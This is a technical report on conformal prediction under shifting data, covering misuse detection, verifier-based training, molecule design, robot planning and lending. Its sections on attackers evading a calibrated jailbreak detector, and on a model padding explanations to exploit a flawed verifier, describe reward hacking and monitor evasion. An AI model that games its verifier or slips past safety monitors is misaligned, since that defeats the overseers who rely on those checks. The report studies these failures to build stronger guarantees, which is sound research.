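All the methods with a margin start from an ordinary case. Someone attacking a chatbot or a spam filter can write the whole input.

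Suppose a detector catches 90% of last year's attacks. An attacker who works out what the other 10% have in common can switch entirely to attacks of that kind, and the detector will catch none of them. The total variation distance d between the new attacks and the old ones is then 0.9, so with α = 0.1 the earlier bound of 1 − α − d guarantees only a detection rate of zero.

Collecting more of last year's attacks only makes the estimate for last year more precise. New attacks can't be exchangeable with the calibration cases, because the attacker chose them to get past the threshold set from those cases. The operator can recalibrate on the new attacks, but the attacker can then study the new threshold.

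Adaptive conformal inference keeps its long-run coverage guarantee even against an attacker who adapts to the predictor, but the operator must find out soon after each prediction whether it was wrong. This is difficult when a successful attack goes unnoticed. The attacker can also concentrate the misses that the guarantee allows in the moments when they do the most damage.

### A guarantee for detecting misuse

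*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) applies conformal prediction to conversations in which a user tries to lead a chatbot gradually into producing content it should refuse. The system gives the conversation a safety score at every turn and ends it the first time the score is at or below a threshold.

To calibrate the threshold, the operator needs malicious conversations in which the first unsafe response is labeled. Each conversation counts as one case, scored by its minimum safety score up to and including that response, just as a robot's whole run is scored by its largest error. With a 90% target and 99 conversations in which the attack succeeds, the threshold is the 90th smallest of these minimums. If a new malicious conversation is exchangeable with the calibration ones, the system ends it before the user sees an unsafe response with probability at least 90%.

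The probability is over malicious conversations only, which makes the guarantee much stronger than one over all traffic. If 95% of users are harmless, a system that never intervened would be safe in at least 95% of all conversations. But the guarantee does not limit how many harmless conversations the system ends, and ending every conversation at the start would satisfy it. It also applies to each conversation separately rather than to all of an attacker's attempts together. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of success, someone who tried twenty times would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

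The guarantee holds even if attackers adapt during a conversation, because the turns within a conversation don't have to be exchangeable. It requires only that the attackers in testing and in deployment are drawn at random from the same pool. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a developer could hire randomly chosen teams of testers to attack the model. This is a reasonable way to get exchangeable test data, but real attackers are not a random sample of hired testers. They can find out what the deployed system blocks and tell each other what works.

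The researchers tested 78 combinations of dataset, classifier and setting, and found no more violations of the guarantee than chance would explain. The guarantee held even with only 15 calibration conversations. But the system's usefulness varied a great deal. With thresholds that ended 5% of harmless conversations, an automated attacker succeeded in 3.8% of its conversations with one model and 10.1% with another. Attacks built from human testers' prompts succeeded 19.8% of the time, or 47.2% when the researchers had told the model to put compliance before safety. In that setting, even ending 12.4% of harmless conversations let 23.6% of attacks through. A 90% guarantee there would presumably require ending even more harmless conversations.

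Zhang and colleagues also calibrated on some attack strategies and tested on others, and the guarantee held in most cases but not all. This is fairly encouraging about the safety scores, but the unseen strategies weren't chosen to beat this particular system. Zhang and colleagues name new attack techniques as a main limitation and suggest the reweighting methods for distribution shift as future work. Those methods need either a known likelihood ratio or old data that still resemble the new, and a determined attacker has no reason to provide either.

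### Training against a verifier

A verifier is a person, program or model that scores the quality of an output, and developers often use these scores as rewards in training. The verifier can be an exact check in mathematics, but it is usually an approximation elsewhere. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 verifiers for robots and found that the fewer resources the scores take to produce, and the earlier and more often they come, the less a high score reveals about the task. Training requires many scores, so it tends to rely on the less credible kind.

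Suppose a verifier correctly gives 90% of a model's answers a score of 0.5 but overrates the other 10%, scoring them 0.9 instead of 0.3. The claim that an answer is at least as good as its score then has 90% coverage. A common training method maximizes the reward, here the verifier's score, minus a penalty for departing from the original model. At the optimum, it multiplies the original probability of an answer with reward R by a factor proportional to e^(R/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, the overrated answers become e⁴, or about 55, times as common relative to the others. Their share rises from 10% to 86%, and coverage drops from 90% to 14%. The average score rises from 0.54 to 0.84, while the true average falls from 0.48 to 0.33. The verifier has not changed, but the calibration sample no longer represents the answers it scores.

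Developers can't easily see this happening because they rarely know the true score. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task where a computer can calculate it exactly. A language model with 4 billion parameters explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action. There are ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested, with 124,416 possible combinations of values, so the computer can list every minimal set of features that settles the decision. The true score rewards explanations for citing those features and penalizes them for citing irrelevant ones.

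The researchers trained the model for 150 steps against several flawed verifiers and recorded an exact verifier's score for every output. One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. At the end of training, it gave an average score of 0.940 on cases from unfamiliar rule sets, but the exact score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised it to 0.871. The model trained on the flawed verifier had learned to pad its explanations. In one example, it cited eight features when only three mattered, and the verifier did not penalize the other five.

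Other flaws had different effects. A verifier that checked only whether the explanation named the right decision soon gave every output full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. Random errors in reading the explanations weakened the training. A language-model judge did no visible harm. Before training, the researchers measured how often each verifier scored the worse of two explanations higher, and whether its scores tended to be too high or too low. These measurements and a short pilot run predicted which kind of failure would occur.

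The fall from 0.731 to 0.667 is modest, given a standard error of about 0.02 on the starting score. The loss compared with training on the exact score is larger and more reliable. It appeared in all ten replication runs and exceeded two standard errors in seven, although its size varied too much to predict. The task is narrow and the model is small.

There is less evidence that this kind of training damages a model's own calibrated probabilities. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for agreeing with wrong answers and for sounding certain. After training, its expected calibration error on 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the original model. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38), so the experiment didn't find the collapse that the title describes. One reason may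 be that the model was resistant to the training. Before training, it corrected the wrong answer instead of agreeing in two of three sampled prompts.

Sahoo then recalibrated the models on 200 questions. The sycophantic model's error fell to 0.042, compared with 0.037 for a model trained on correct answers and 0.060 for the original. The sycophantic model ended up better calibrated than the original and very slightly worse than the model trained on correct answers, though Sahoo takes that small gap as a sign of lasting damage.

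### Do calibrated rewards help?

In the example with the overrated answers, those with a score of 0.9 should score 0.3 both before and after training. Someone who had measured this in advance could have replaced the 0.9 with 0.3, and training would then have made those answers rarer. So a verifier whose scores are calibrated for each prompt can withstand this idealized training, even though its marginal coverage can't. But real training may favour some answers over others with the same score, and may reach kinds of answer too rare to appear in the calibration sample.

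*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that calibrating rewards reduces reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. The paper uses "calibrating" in a different sense from the rest of this report. It means replacing an answer's reward with the probability that the answer beats a random one from the original model to the same prompt, with ties counting half. This puts all prompts on the same scale from 0 to 1, so a few extreme rewards can't dominate training.

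But the method doesn't change how the verifier ranks answers. In the example, the overrated answers would get 0.95 and the others 0.45. This widens the gap from 0.4 to 0.5, so with the same β, training would favour the overrated answers even more. The method can help when the problem is the scale of the rewards, but not when the verifier ranks answers wrongly.

The more dependable repair is to freeze the trained model, collect fresh outputs from it, have people label their true quality, and recalibrate the verifier on those labels. This restores the ordinary guarantee for new outputs from the frozen model on similar prompts. If training must continue, developers can limit how far each update moves the model and treat the update as a bounded perturbation. Otherwise they need new labels after every round, because each round of training against the verifier changes the outputs.

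## Agents whose own choices shift the data

A laboratory trains a model on the proteins it has measured, then makes the proteins that the model rates highest. Because the laboratory chose them this way, the new proteins come from a different distribution. A given protein glows just as brightly whether the laboratory picked it with a model or at random. Since only the mix of proteins has changed, and the laboratory knows how it changed the mix, this shift is easier to correct than one caused by a storm or an attack.

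### A model that proposes its own test cases

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues named this situation feedback covariate shift in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (2022). The training cases are drawn independently from one distribution, and they then determine a new distribution from which the next input is drawn. The distribution of outcomes for any given input stays the same. Under ordinary covariate shift, such as when a rival closes its rural depots, the new input distribution does not depend on the training cases.

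In their first experiment, the design procedure proposes protein x with probability proportional to e^(λ·μ(x)), where μ(x) is the brightness that the model predicts and λ sets how strongly the procedure favors high predictions. At λ = 0, all proteins are equally likely. At λ = 6, a protein with a predicted brightness of 1.5 is e⁶, or about 400, times as likely as one with 0.5. A high λ therefore makes the procedure propose more proteins whose brightness the model overestimates, which is the winner's curse again.

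The repair uses likelihood-ratio weights, as for ordinary covariate shift, but each weight has to allow for the feedback. Fannjiang and colleagues use full conformal prediction, which trains and calibrates on the same cases. For a newly designed protein, it works as follows:

1. Pick a candidate brightness y for the designed protein.
2. Swap the designed protein, with brightness y, for training protein i, and refit the model.
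3. Work out how likely the design procedure would then have been to propose protein i. Divide this by the probability of drawing protein i for the original training data. The result is the weight of protein i.
4. Do this for every training protein, and compute the designed protein's own weight from the original model.
5. Keep y in the prediction set if the designed protein's score is at most the weighted 90% threshold.

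If the original draw gave each of 8,192 proteins an equal chance and the refitted procedure would propose protein i one time in 1,000, then protein i has a weight of about 8.2. With these weights, coverage is at least 1−α for any model, as long as the procedure never proposes a protein that the original draw could not have produced.

Refitting the model for every protein and every candidate y takes a lot of computation, although some simple models need only one fit per protein. If the laboratory has plenty of data, it can instead keep some proteins out of training and use them for calibration. Once the model is fixed, the distribution of its proposals is fixed too, and ordinary reweighting is enough.

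The researchers tested the method on all 8,192 combinations of two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions. The brightness of every combination was known, so they could check every design. They trained on 96, 192 or 384 proteins and repeated each setting 2,000 times. For blue fluorescence, coverage stayed close to the 90% target and never exceeded 92.4%. But with 96 training proteins and λ at 4 or above, many intervals spanned the whole range of brightness in the data. Weights that ignored the feedback often gave even wider intervals, so the simpler method erred toward caution here.

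A second experiment involved designing the shell of a virus that carries gene therapies, with 10,000 calibration cases. Coverage was again close to 90%. But at the boldest setting, more than 17% of designs had infinite intervals. Those always contain the true value, so the finite intervals must have contained it only about 88% of the time.

### Why many rounds are harder

Laboratories usually repeat the cycle. By the third round, the data include designs that earlier models chose, each depending on everything measured before it. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* gives weights that restore coverage even here. Imagine all n+1 cases in a pile, with their order lost. The weight of case i is the probability that it was the last to arrive:

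wᵢ = (total probability of the orders that end with case i) / (total probability of all orders).

If the data are exchangeable, every order is equally likely, so each weight is 1/(n+1) and the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction. The proof works for any joint distribution with a density.

The weights are hard to compute. A hundred cases have about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders, and for most data nobody knows the probability of any of them. Design problems are more manageable because the probability of each measurement, given the design, is the same in every order and cancels out. This leaves only the probability that each model would have proposed each case, which the laboratory can calculate. The initial cases are also interchangeable, so with n of them there are (n+1)(n+2)…(n+t) orders to consider after t rounds. For 32 initial proteins and five rounds, this is 33 × 34 × 35 × 36 × 37,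 or about 52 million, and full conformal prediction needs a separately fitted model for each order.

The paper therefore uses only the terms from the last few rounds. With two rounds, the 52 million fall to 36 × 37 = 1,332. This approximation gives up the exact guarantee, but in five rounds of protein design it kept coverage above the target, while the one-round weights fell short in rounds two to four. Over 70 rounds of active learning, in which a model selects the cases to be labelled, it also kept its coverage, but adaptive conformal inference did not. As before, some intervals were infinite.

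### Describing a policy and choosing one

All these weights describe the uncertainty of a procedure that has already been chosen, but Fannjiang and colleagues also recommend using the intervals to choose the procedure. For red fluorescence, raising λ above 2 kept increasing the predicted brightness but widened the intervals so much that fewer of them lay entirely above the brightness of a natural parent protein. They therefore suggest that a laboratory might keep λ at 2 or below.

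This is sensible advice, but the guarantee for a fixed λ doesn't cover a λ chosen this way. As with the ten suppliers, the policy that looks safest may just be the one whose risk the laboratory has most underestimated.

The choice also makes the weights wrong. They are calculated by comparing the old distribution of designs with the new one, on the assumption that the new one was fixed before anyone looked at the calibration data. If the laboratory used those data to choose the policy, a different calibration sample might have led to a different policy, and the weights don't account for this.

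Splitting the data avoids both problems, as it did for choosing a model. But if the chosen policy fails the check on the second half, the laboratory has no policy to deploy.

### Conformal policy control

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, make the choice part of the calibration. Their method starts with a safe policy π₀, whose expected loss is already at most α, and an optimised policy πₜ, which may have come from any training process. It then blends the two by capping how much more often the new policy may take any action:

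π_β(a | x) is proportional to min(πₜ(a | x), β · π₀(a | x)).

Here x is the context, such as a question or a starting protein, and a is the action. The blend is the safe policy when the cap β is very small and the optimised policy when β is very large.

Suppose a laboratory's designs are all either familiar or radical, and that 5% of the familiar designs and 35% of the radical ones are impossible to make. The laboratory doesn't know these rates.

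| Policy | Familiar designs | Radical designs | Impossible to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| Cap β = 1 | 67% | 33% | 15% |
| Cap β = 2 | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Optimised, no cap | 20% | 80% | 29% |

If the laboratory tolerates 20% failures, the ideal cap is 2. To look for it, the laboratory needs only designs that it has already made under the safe policy. The method tries caps from the smallest upwards. For each one, it weights every past design by how likely the capped policy is to propose it relative to the safe policy, and checks whether

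Σ w̃ᵢ ℓᵢ + w̃_max · B ≤ α.

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on past design i, w̃ᵢ is its share of the total weight, B is the largest possible loss, and w̃_max is the largest share the next design could have. The last term covers the worst case, in which the next design fails and carries as much weight as possible.

Suppose the laboratory has 200 past designs, and 9 of the 180 familiar ones and 7 of the 20 radical ones failed. At β = 2, a familiar design has weight 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a radical one has weight 0.5/0.1, or 5. The failures have a total weight of 5 + 35 = 40, and the next design adds 5, making 45. All the designs, including the next one, have a total weight of 205. The estimated risk is therefore 45/205, or about 22%, so this cap fails the check. The search stops at about β = 1.58, where 44% of designs are radical and the true failure rate is about 18%.

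The order of the search matters because risk doesn't always rise with the cap. A slightly bolder policy might favour designs that fail, and a much bolder one might replace them with designs that work. The method stops at the first failed check, even if a larger cap would pass. Otherwise it would tend to pick a cap whose risk had been underestimated by chance.

The laboratory can produce designs by rejection sampling. It draws a design from the optimised policy and keeps it with probability min(1, β·π₀/πₜ). At β = 1.58, it keeps every familiar design and about 20% of the radical ones. Out of 1,000 draws, it keeps 200 familiar and 158 radical designs, which is the right mixture. The laboratory does not have to list all possible designs, and it can change α without retraining either policy. When the cap is small, drawing from the safe policy instead rejects fewer designs.

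Developers limit how far training moves a policy, usually by penalizing distance from the old one. But a penalty weight of 0.1, for example, doesn't correspond to any particular failure rate, so they find a suitable weight by trial and error. Conformal policy control instead calculates the limit from a target failure rate.

### The price of choosing

The guarantee is that the expected loss of the chosen policy is at most

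α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where ε measures how unstable the cap is. It is the expected relative change in β when one case in the data is exchanged for another. With B = 1, α = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 24%.

The second term arises because the cap depends on which case, from a pile containing the past cases and the new one, is missing from the calibration data. If the cap were the same whichever case turned out to be the new one, the weighted check would keep the expected loss at or below α. The formula for the capped policy limits the effect of this dependence, because a small change in the cap changes the policy only slightly. Raising β by 10% raises min(πₜ, β·π₀) by at most 10% for any action, and raises the total over all actions by at most 10%. The probability of an action therefore changes by a factor of at most 1.1 in either direction.

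Instability can be large when few past cases resemble the new ones. In the example, if one of the seven failed radical designs had worked, the cap would have been 2.14 instead of 1.58. With 2,000 past designs in the same proportions, the same change would move the cap only from 1.95 to 2.01. A laboratory with little data should therefore not assume that the guarantee is simply α.

Prinster and colleagues use the same cautious search to extend conformal risk control to losses that can increase as the threshold becomes more cautious. Suppose a medical chatbot's answer contains a false claim with confidence 0.9 and two true ones with confidence 0.8 and 0.6. The full answer is one-third false, but raising the confidence threshold to 0.85 removes both true claims and makes it entirely false. For such losses, the method starts at the safest threshold and relaxes it until the estimated risk, with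 an allowance for the new case, exceeds α. The expected loss is at most α + Kε, where K bounds how fast the loss changes with the threshold and ε is the expected change in the threshold when one case is exchanged.

The search order alone does not guarantee that the expected loss stays within the target α. In one counterexample with three cases, whichever case is new, the other two lead the method to the setting where the new case has its largest loss, so the expected loss is 1.5α. If K is known, the user can set a stricter target to allow for the instability term.

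### Three experiments

The first experiment tested this extension of risk control rather than the capped policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered medical questions, GPT-4o had divided the answers into separate claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo had checked each claim against a reference answer. The method removed claims below a confidence threshold to keep the average share of false claims among those remaining at or below a chosen target. Over 25 random splits, it met every target from 0.5% to 10%. It also kept at least as many true claims as two older methods, and often many more.

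The result is better than the theorem suggests. The share of false claims jumps whenever a claim drops out, so K is very large and the bound rules out almost nothing. The experiment therefore supports the method in practice but does not really test its guarantee.

In the second experiment, a model chose which records to add to its training data, favouring those it was most uncertain about. The three datasets covered robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending. The researchers invented a rule that made unusual records more likely to violate a constraint, so favouring uncertain records led the model towards violations. With α = 0.2, the capped policy kept violations at the target while the model's test error fell. On some datasets the final error was lower than without the cap, which is less surprising because the researchers had also made the labels of violating records noisier, so avoiding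 those records gave the model cleaner data.

The third and hardest experiment used an artificial problem that imitates protein design, in which certain neighbouring symbols make a sequence infeasible. A language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols. The safe policy came from training on earlier improvements found by a genetic algorithm. The researchers then trained the model for 20 more rounds to prefer higher-scoring sequences, using a technique already known to produce many infeasible ones.

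Without control, the share of infeasible proposals quickly passed 80%. With the cap, it followed the chosen α, and scores still improved. Moderate control, with α above 0.6, did slightly better than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. But a policy isn't safe if 60% of its actions violate a constraint. An α that high only limits wasted experiments, and the result doesn't show that an agent can improve as fast when violations have to be rare.

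### When the assumptions fail

If no larger cap passes the check, the method falls back on the starting policy π₀, so the guarantee depends on π₀ being safe. Past data can be used to test this, since the estimated risk of π₀ should be below α. Prinster and colleagues argue that any policy whose risk the user accepts can serve as π₀. That is reasonable for a laboratory with years of records, but less so for a new kind of agent with no record.

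The safe policy also limits how fast the agent can explore. Suppose only one in a thousand of the safe policy's designs is radical, and none of the 200 past designs was. If 10 of those 200 failed and α is still 0.2, the largest cap that passes is about 7.5, and radical designs make up at most 3.6% of the next round. This caution is sensible because the laboratory has never tried a radical design. Later rounds can explore further once some radical designs have been made and tested, but the agent can never take an action that the safe policy could never take.

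The laboratory must also calculate how likely each policy was to take each action. This is straightforward for a language model that writes a sequence symbol by symbol, because it assigns a probability to every symbol. Many other design procedures improve a known protein through small changes, and there is no known formula for the probability of the final result. Fannjiang and colleagues point out that a laboratory can estimate this probability by running the procedure many times. The weights are then estimates too, so the exact guarantee no longer applies.

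Even when the probabilities are known, the exact weights over several rounds are still intractable. Prinster and colleagues treat all past data as independent draws from a mixture of the earlier policies, which ignores how each round depended on the last. They also estimate the next action's largest possible weight from a sample of proposals. If the sample misses a rare action with a much larger weight, the estimate is too low and the check makes too small an allowance for that action. The policy-control experiments met their targets with these approximations, but the theorem covers only exact weights.

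The contexts must also stay stable, because the cap limits only changes in the agent's own behaviour. If a medical chatbot starts to get different questions, the operator has to recalibrate or accept some loss of control.

Finally, α limits only an average, so the laboratory's policy can meet its 20% target while 35% of its radical designs fail. The limit also applies to each round separately, so the chance of at least one serious accident still grows with the number of rounds.

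## Environments that react to the decision

Selecting a protein doesn't change how brightly it glows, but a car's plan can change the pedestrian path being predicted, because the pedestrian may step aside when the car comes close. Likelihood-ratio weights can correct for this only if the old data include runs in which the car drove as it would under the new plan. A planner that follows one fixed plan at a time has no such runs.

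### A car and a pedestrian

Suppose a planner assumes that pedestrians don't react to the car, draws a tube around a pedestrian's predicted path, and keeps the car out of it. With a cautious radius of 2 metres, the car passes at a distance, pedestrians hardly notice it, and 90% of them stay within 0.5 metres of the prediction. The engineers therefore cut the radius to 0.5 metres. The car now drives closer, pedestrians step aside, and the tube would need a radius of 0.8 metres to contain 90% of their paths. If the engineers widen it to 0.8 metres, the car's plan changes again, and so do the paths. Each radius is calibrated correctly for the plan that produced the data, but using it changes the plan, so the 90% coverage may no longer hold.

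Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, break this circle by bounding in advance how much a new plan could change the pedestrian's path. Their method works in rounds:

1. Start with a margin r that is wide enough to be safe, and plan the car's route with it.
2. Drive that plan many times, and score each run by the pedestrian's largest distance from the predicted path.
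3. Compute the conformal threshold q from these scores.
4. Bound how much further a pedestrian could stray under the next plan, and add this to q to get the next margin.
5. Plan a new route with that margin, and repeat.

The bound in step 4 is the product of two numbers. The first limits how far the pedestrian's path can move for each unit of change in the car's controls. The second limits how much the controls change for each metre of change in the margin. Their product, κ, limits how far the path can move per metre of margin. If κ is 0.25, changing the margin by 1 metre moves the pedestrian by at most 25 centimetres at any moment. The next margin r′ must therefore satisfy

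r′ ≥ q + κ·|r′ − r|.

The new margin appears on both sides because the correction depends on how much the margin changes. The smallest solution is

r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ) if q ≤ r,

r′ = (q − κr)/(1 − κ) if q > r.

In the example, r is 2 metres and q is 0.5 metres, so with κ = 0.25 the next margin is (0.5 + 0.5)/1.25 = 0.8 metres. Reducing the margin by 1.2 metres can move the pedestrian by at most 0.3 metres, and the new margin equals q plus this maximum shift. The proof is the same as for the robust threshold against attackers, with the change of plan in place of the attack. If the planner can find a route that avoids the wider tube, the new plan is safe with the promised probability before anyone drives it.

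The researchers also allow for an unlucky calibration sample. To be 95% confident of 90% coverage with 1,000 runs, they use the 939th smallest score as q, instead of the 901st. But this confidence applies to each round separately, so the union bound gives no guarantee over 20 rounds. Splitting a total 5% chance of failure among the 20 rounds would solve this, and would only raise q to the 955th score.

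### Staying safe and settling down

The update formula always gives a safe margin if κ is below 1. If κ is 1 or more, the formula can still shrink a margin that is too wide. But if a margin is too narrow, no wider one is certain to be safe, because each extra metre might move the pedestrian a further metre or more.

The margin can be safe in every round without ever settling. The paper's convergence theorem requires κ to be below 1/3. Let r\* be the margin that matches the behaviour it causes, so that when the car plans with r\*, exactly 90% of pedestrians stay within r\* of the prediction. Apart from sampling error, one round multiplies the distance from r\* by at most

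2κ/(1 − κ).

The pedestrian's reaction and the formula's correction can each contribute κ times the old distance. The formula for widening divides their sum by 1 − κ, which gives up to 2κ/(1 − κ) times the old distance. This factor is below 1 only if κ is below 1/3.

This condition is sufficient but often stricter than necessary. In rounds when the margin shrinks, the factor is 2κ/(1 + κ), which is below 1 for every κ below 1. At κ = 0.6, such a round reduces the distance from r\* by at least a quarter, again apart from sampling error, while a round that widens the margin could triple the distance. A car that starts with a very wide margin mostly shrinks it, so the margin may well settle even when the theorem doesn't apply.

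In practice, finding κ is the harder problem. The general formula for the pedestrian's sensitivity assumes that small differences between two runs grow as fast as possible at every step. If differences can grow by 5% per step, a constant disturbance can add up to 209 times its size over 50 steps and about 350,000 times over 200. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that this bound can be far too conservative. They suggest planning with a range of margins and using the steepest change observed, but this adds another source of error to the guarantee.

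The car's plan can also jump. With a margin of 1 metre, the car might pass in front of the pedestrian, and with 1.01 metres it might have to go behind. No finite limit on how fast the plan changes with the margin can hold at such a jump. The researchers derive their limit for convex planning problems, in which any mixture of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. Avoiding a pedestrian isn't a convex problem, since a path halfway between passing on the left and passing on the right hits the pedestrian. A slower version of the method avoids this difficulty by trying candidate margins, planning a route for each and measuring how much the plan changes. It still needs a bound on how the pedestrian reacts.

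### Lost coverage and lost safety

In the first experiment, a simulated pedestrian walked at a steady speed while the car pushed them away, more strongly at close range. The researchers deliberately left this push out of the predictor. They set a coverage target of 90% and ran 1,000 simulations per round. The corrected method shrank the margin until it settled at about 0.78, and coverage of the pedestrian's path stayed on target throughout.

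When the researchers recalibrated in every round but left out the correction, coverage fell to near zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the margin had stabilised. Coverage also collapsed when they calibrated once and kept that margin. It was only about 0.54, which gave the car a more efficient route but did not provide the guaranteed coverage. Coverage probably fell so far because the simulated pedestrians differed little from one another. When the car came closer, it pushed nearly all of them past the old threshold, not just the unusual 10%.

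In the second experiment, one quadcopter flew among five others, with κ set to 0.6. The starting margin was 8 metres and the first threshold was about 1.31 metres, so the next margin was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres. By the fifth update, the margin had fallen to about 1 metre and the quadcopter flew straighter, while coverage stayed above 90%. The methods without the correction made less progress towards the goal, but none of them had a collision.

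Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to how the other quadcopters were trained. They had all learned to avoid collisions in a group where the others did the same, so they stayed out of the way and their paths changed little when the margin changed. The experiment therefore barely tests the correction. The researchers also computed a separate threshold for each of the five neighbours and used the largest, which gives 90% coverage for each neighbour but guarantees only 50% for all five at once. Scoring each run by the largest error across all five would have fixed this.

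Coverage fails when the pedestrian leaves the tube, whereas safety fails when the car gets too close. If the car avoids the whole tube, it can get too close only when the pedestrian leaves it, but a pedestrian can also leave it harmlessly. In the car simulation, pedestrians were pushed directly away from the car, so many of the misses were presumably people getting out of its way. An operator who counts only collisions could have a collision-free record even if the coverage guarantee fails, because the other agents are avoiding the vehicle. That record may not last if the quadcopter moves to airspace where its neighbours expect it to give way.

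### Teams of robots

A pedestrian's reactions are hard to bound. A bound is more realistic for a team of robots when one designer controls the software they all run. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the method to teams that share information and work on a task together.

Errors within a team are often related, so they treat a whole mission as one calibration case. The user can choose how many robots may fail. If four of five tracking robots must stay within their error bounds, the mission's score is the fourth smallest of the five robots' largest errors. Robots of different kinds, such as ground vehicles and drones, have separate margins. Changing the drones' margin can also disturb the ground vehicles, so the margin for each kind c must satisfy

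r′_c ≥ q_c + κ_c · (overall change in all the margins).

The method picks small margins that meet all these conditions. If no margins do, it returns to the starting margins, which must already be safe. This fallback lets the method work even when κ is above 1, though slowly. In a task where ground vehicles and drones kept formation around obstacles, the values of κ were 9.4 and 10.3, so a margin could close at most about a tenth of the gap to its threshold in each round.

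In that task, the full method kept mission coverage above the 90% target for both kinds of robot over ten updates. Without the correction, coverage fell below the target after the first update, and more robots hit obstacles. Safety fell along with coverage, unlike in the quadcopter study. When each robot calibrated its own margin and ignored changes in the others' margins, the drones' coverage also fell below the target after the fifth update.

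For another task, in which six drones carried a load together, Cherenson and Panagou derived κ from the equations of motion. They got 0.11 for the light drones and 0.32 for the heavy ones, and every sensitivity they measured in simulation was below these limits. Coverage was 99.9% and 96.1%, so the margins were wider than necessary. They set κ without such a derivation for the formation task and a third task, target tracking, so the guarantee there depends on the sensitivity staying within the values they chose.

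### Predictions that change a population

A bank's default forecasts can change who defaults. Applicants learn what the bank looks for and adjust their applications, and a loan can help someone through a bad month or add to debts they already can't pay. Performative prediction is the study of predictions that change the outcomes they are meant to predict. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the framework in 2020. It maps each model f to D(f), the distribution of data that results from deploying f. A model is performatively stable if it is the best available model for the data that results from its own deployment, so retraining on that data would return the same model.

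The bank's problem resembles the car's, except that a population of applicants reacts instead of a pedestrian. The bank can start by sending every application to a human reviewer, then gradually let the model approve more. At each stage, the bank has data on how people behaved under the old rule but needs to know what will happen under the new one.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, give a procedure for this. Let λ be a dial that makes the rule more cautious as it rises, with a setting so cautious that the loss is zero. The procedure starts there. In each round it collects n cases under the current setting λ_old, and moves to the lowest λ for which

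R̂(λ) + c + τ·(λ_old − λ) ≤ α.

R̂(λ) is the average loss the new setting would have had on the cases just collected, and c is an allowance for sampling error. The last term allows for people's reactions. The guarantee requires τ to be at least γ, the fastest rate at which the distribution of losses can shift as the setting changes.

Suppose the dial is at 0.8, where the average loss is 0.05, and on current data the loss would rise by 0.05 for every 0.1 that the dial falls. The target α is 0.3 and c is 0.04. A bank that ignored reactions would lower the dial to 0.38 in one step. A bank that accounts for them with τ = 1.5 stops at 0.695, collects new data there and then decides on the next step.

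The procedure guarantees that, with probability at least 1−δ, the expected loss is at most α at every setting the bank deploys and at least α − Δα at the final one, for a Δα the user chooses. The lower bound rules out keeping the loss low by never approving anyone automatically. If the sample is too small for the chosen Δα, the procedure reports at the outset that the lower bound can't be guaranteed and returns the safest setting.

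Li and colleagues tested the procedure on a public credit dataset, where a model predicted serious payment problems. In their simulation, any applicant who could get approved by lowering their predicted risk by 0.3 did so. With 2,000 cases per round, α = 0.3 and Δα = 0.082, the process stayed within the target and ended close to it whenever τ was large enough for the theorem to apply. Some smaller values of τ also worked. Larger values of τ led to smaller steps and more rounds.

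A target of 0.3 let the model automatically approve up to 60% of the applicants who went on to have payment problems. Each such approval counted as a loss of 1, the loss was averaged over all applicants, and the researchers had balanced the data so that half of the applicants had payment problems. In the original data only about 6% did, so even approving all of them would give an average loss of only about 0.06. For the original data, the researchers therefore controlled the average of the worst 10% of losses instead. This required 10,000 cases per round and a τ ten times as large as γ, because a shift that is small on average can fall entirely on the worst tenth.

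The researchers wrote the rule for how applicants reacted, so they could check that γ was at most 1.38. A real bank would have to guess γ. The theory also assumes that people have fully reacted to the current setting by the time the bank collects its data. If applicants take a year to learn a new rule and the bank recalibrates every month, each step will look safer than it is.

### Coverage after the system settles

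Instead of protecting every step, a bank might retrain until its model stops changing and ask for coverage there. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, work out when this is possible and how much data it takes. They measure feedback by a number L, which limits how far the data can shift when the model changes:

total variation distance between D(f) and D(g) ≤ L · (distance between f and g).

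In the lending example, the bank approves everyone whose credit score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above a cutoff. L is the effect of a loan on the chance of default, multiplied by the highest density of applicants at any score. If a loan changes that chance by 20 percentage points and the density is at most 2, L is 0.4. Moving the cutoff by 0.05 then changes the decision for at most 10% of applicants and shifts the data by at most 0.02.

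Suppose retraining ends at a model within distance ε of the stable one, and the bank then calibrates on fresh cases collected under that model. Coverage at equilibrium is at least

1 − α − Lε.

This is the earlier distribution shift bound, with a total variation distance of at most Lε. With L = 0.4 and ε = 0.05, the loss is at most 2 percentage points.

Reaching the equilibrium is the expensive part, because feedback magnifies errors. Suppose the default rate is 10% plus 0.8 times the forecast, perhaps because the bank charges more interest when it expects more defaults. A forecast of 50% then leads to a default rate of 10% + 40% = 50%, so the system is stable there. If the 10% were really 11%, the stable point would be 55%. An error of one point has become an error of five, which is 1/(1−L) times as large. Halving a statistical error takes four times as much data, so the amount of data needed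 grows as

1/(1 − L)².

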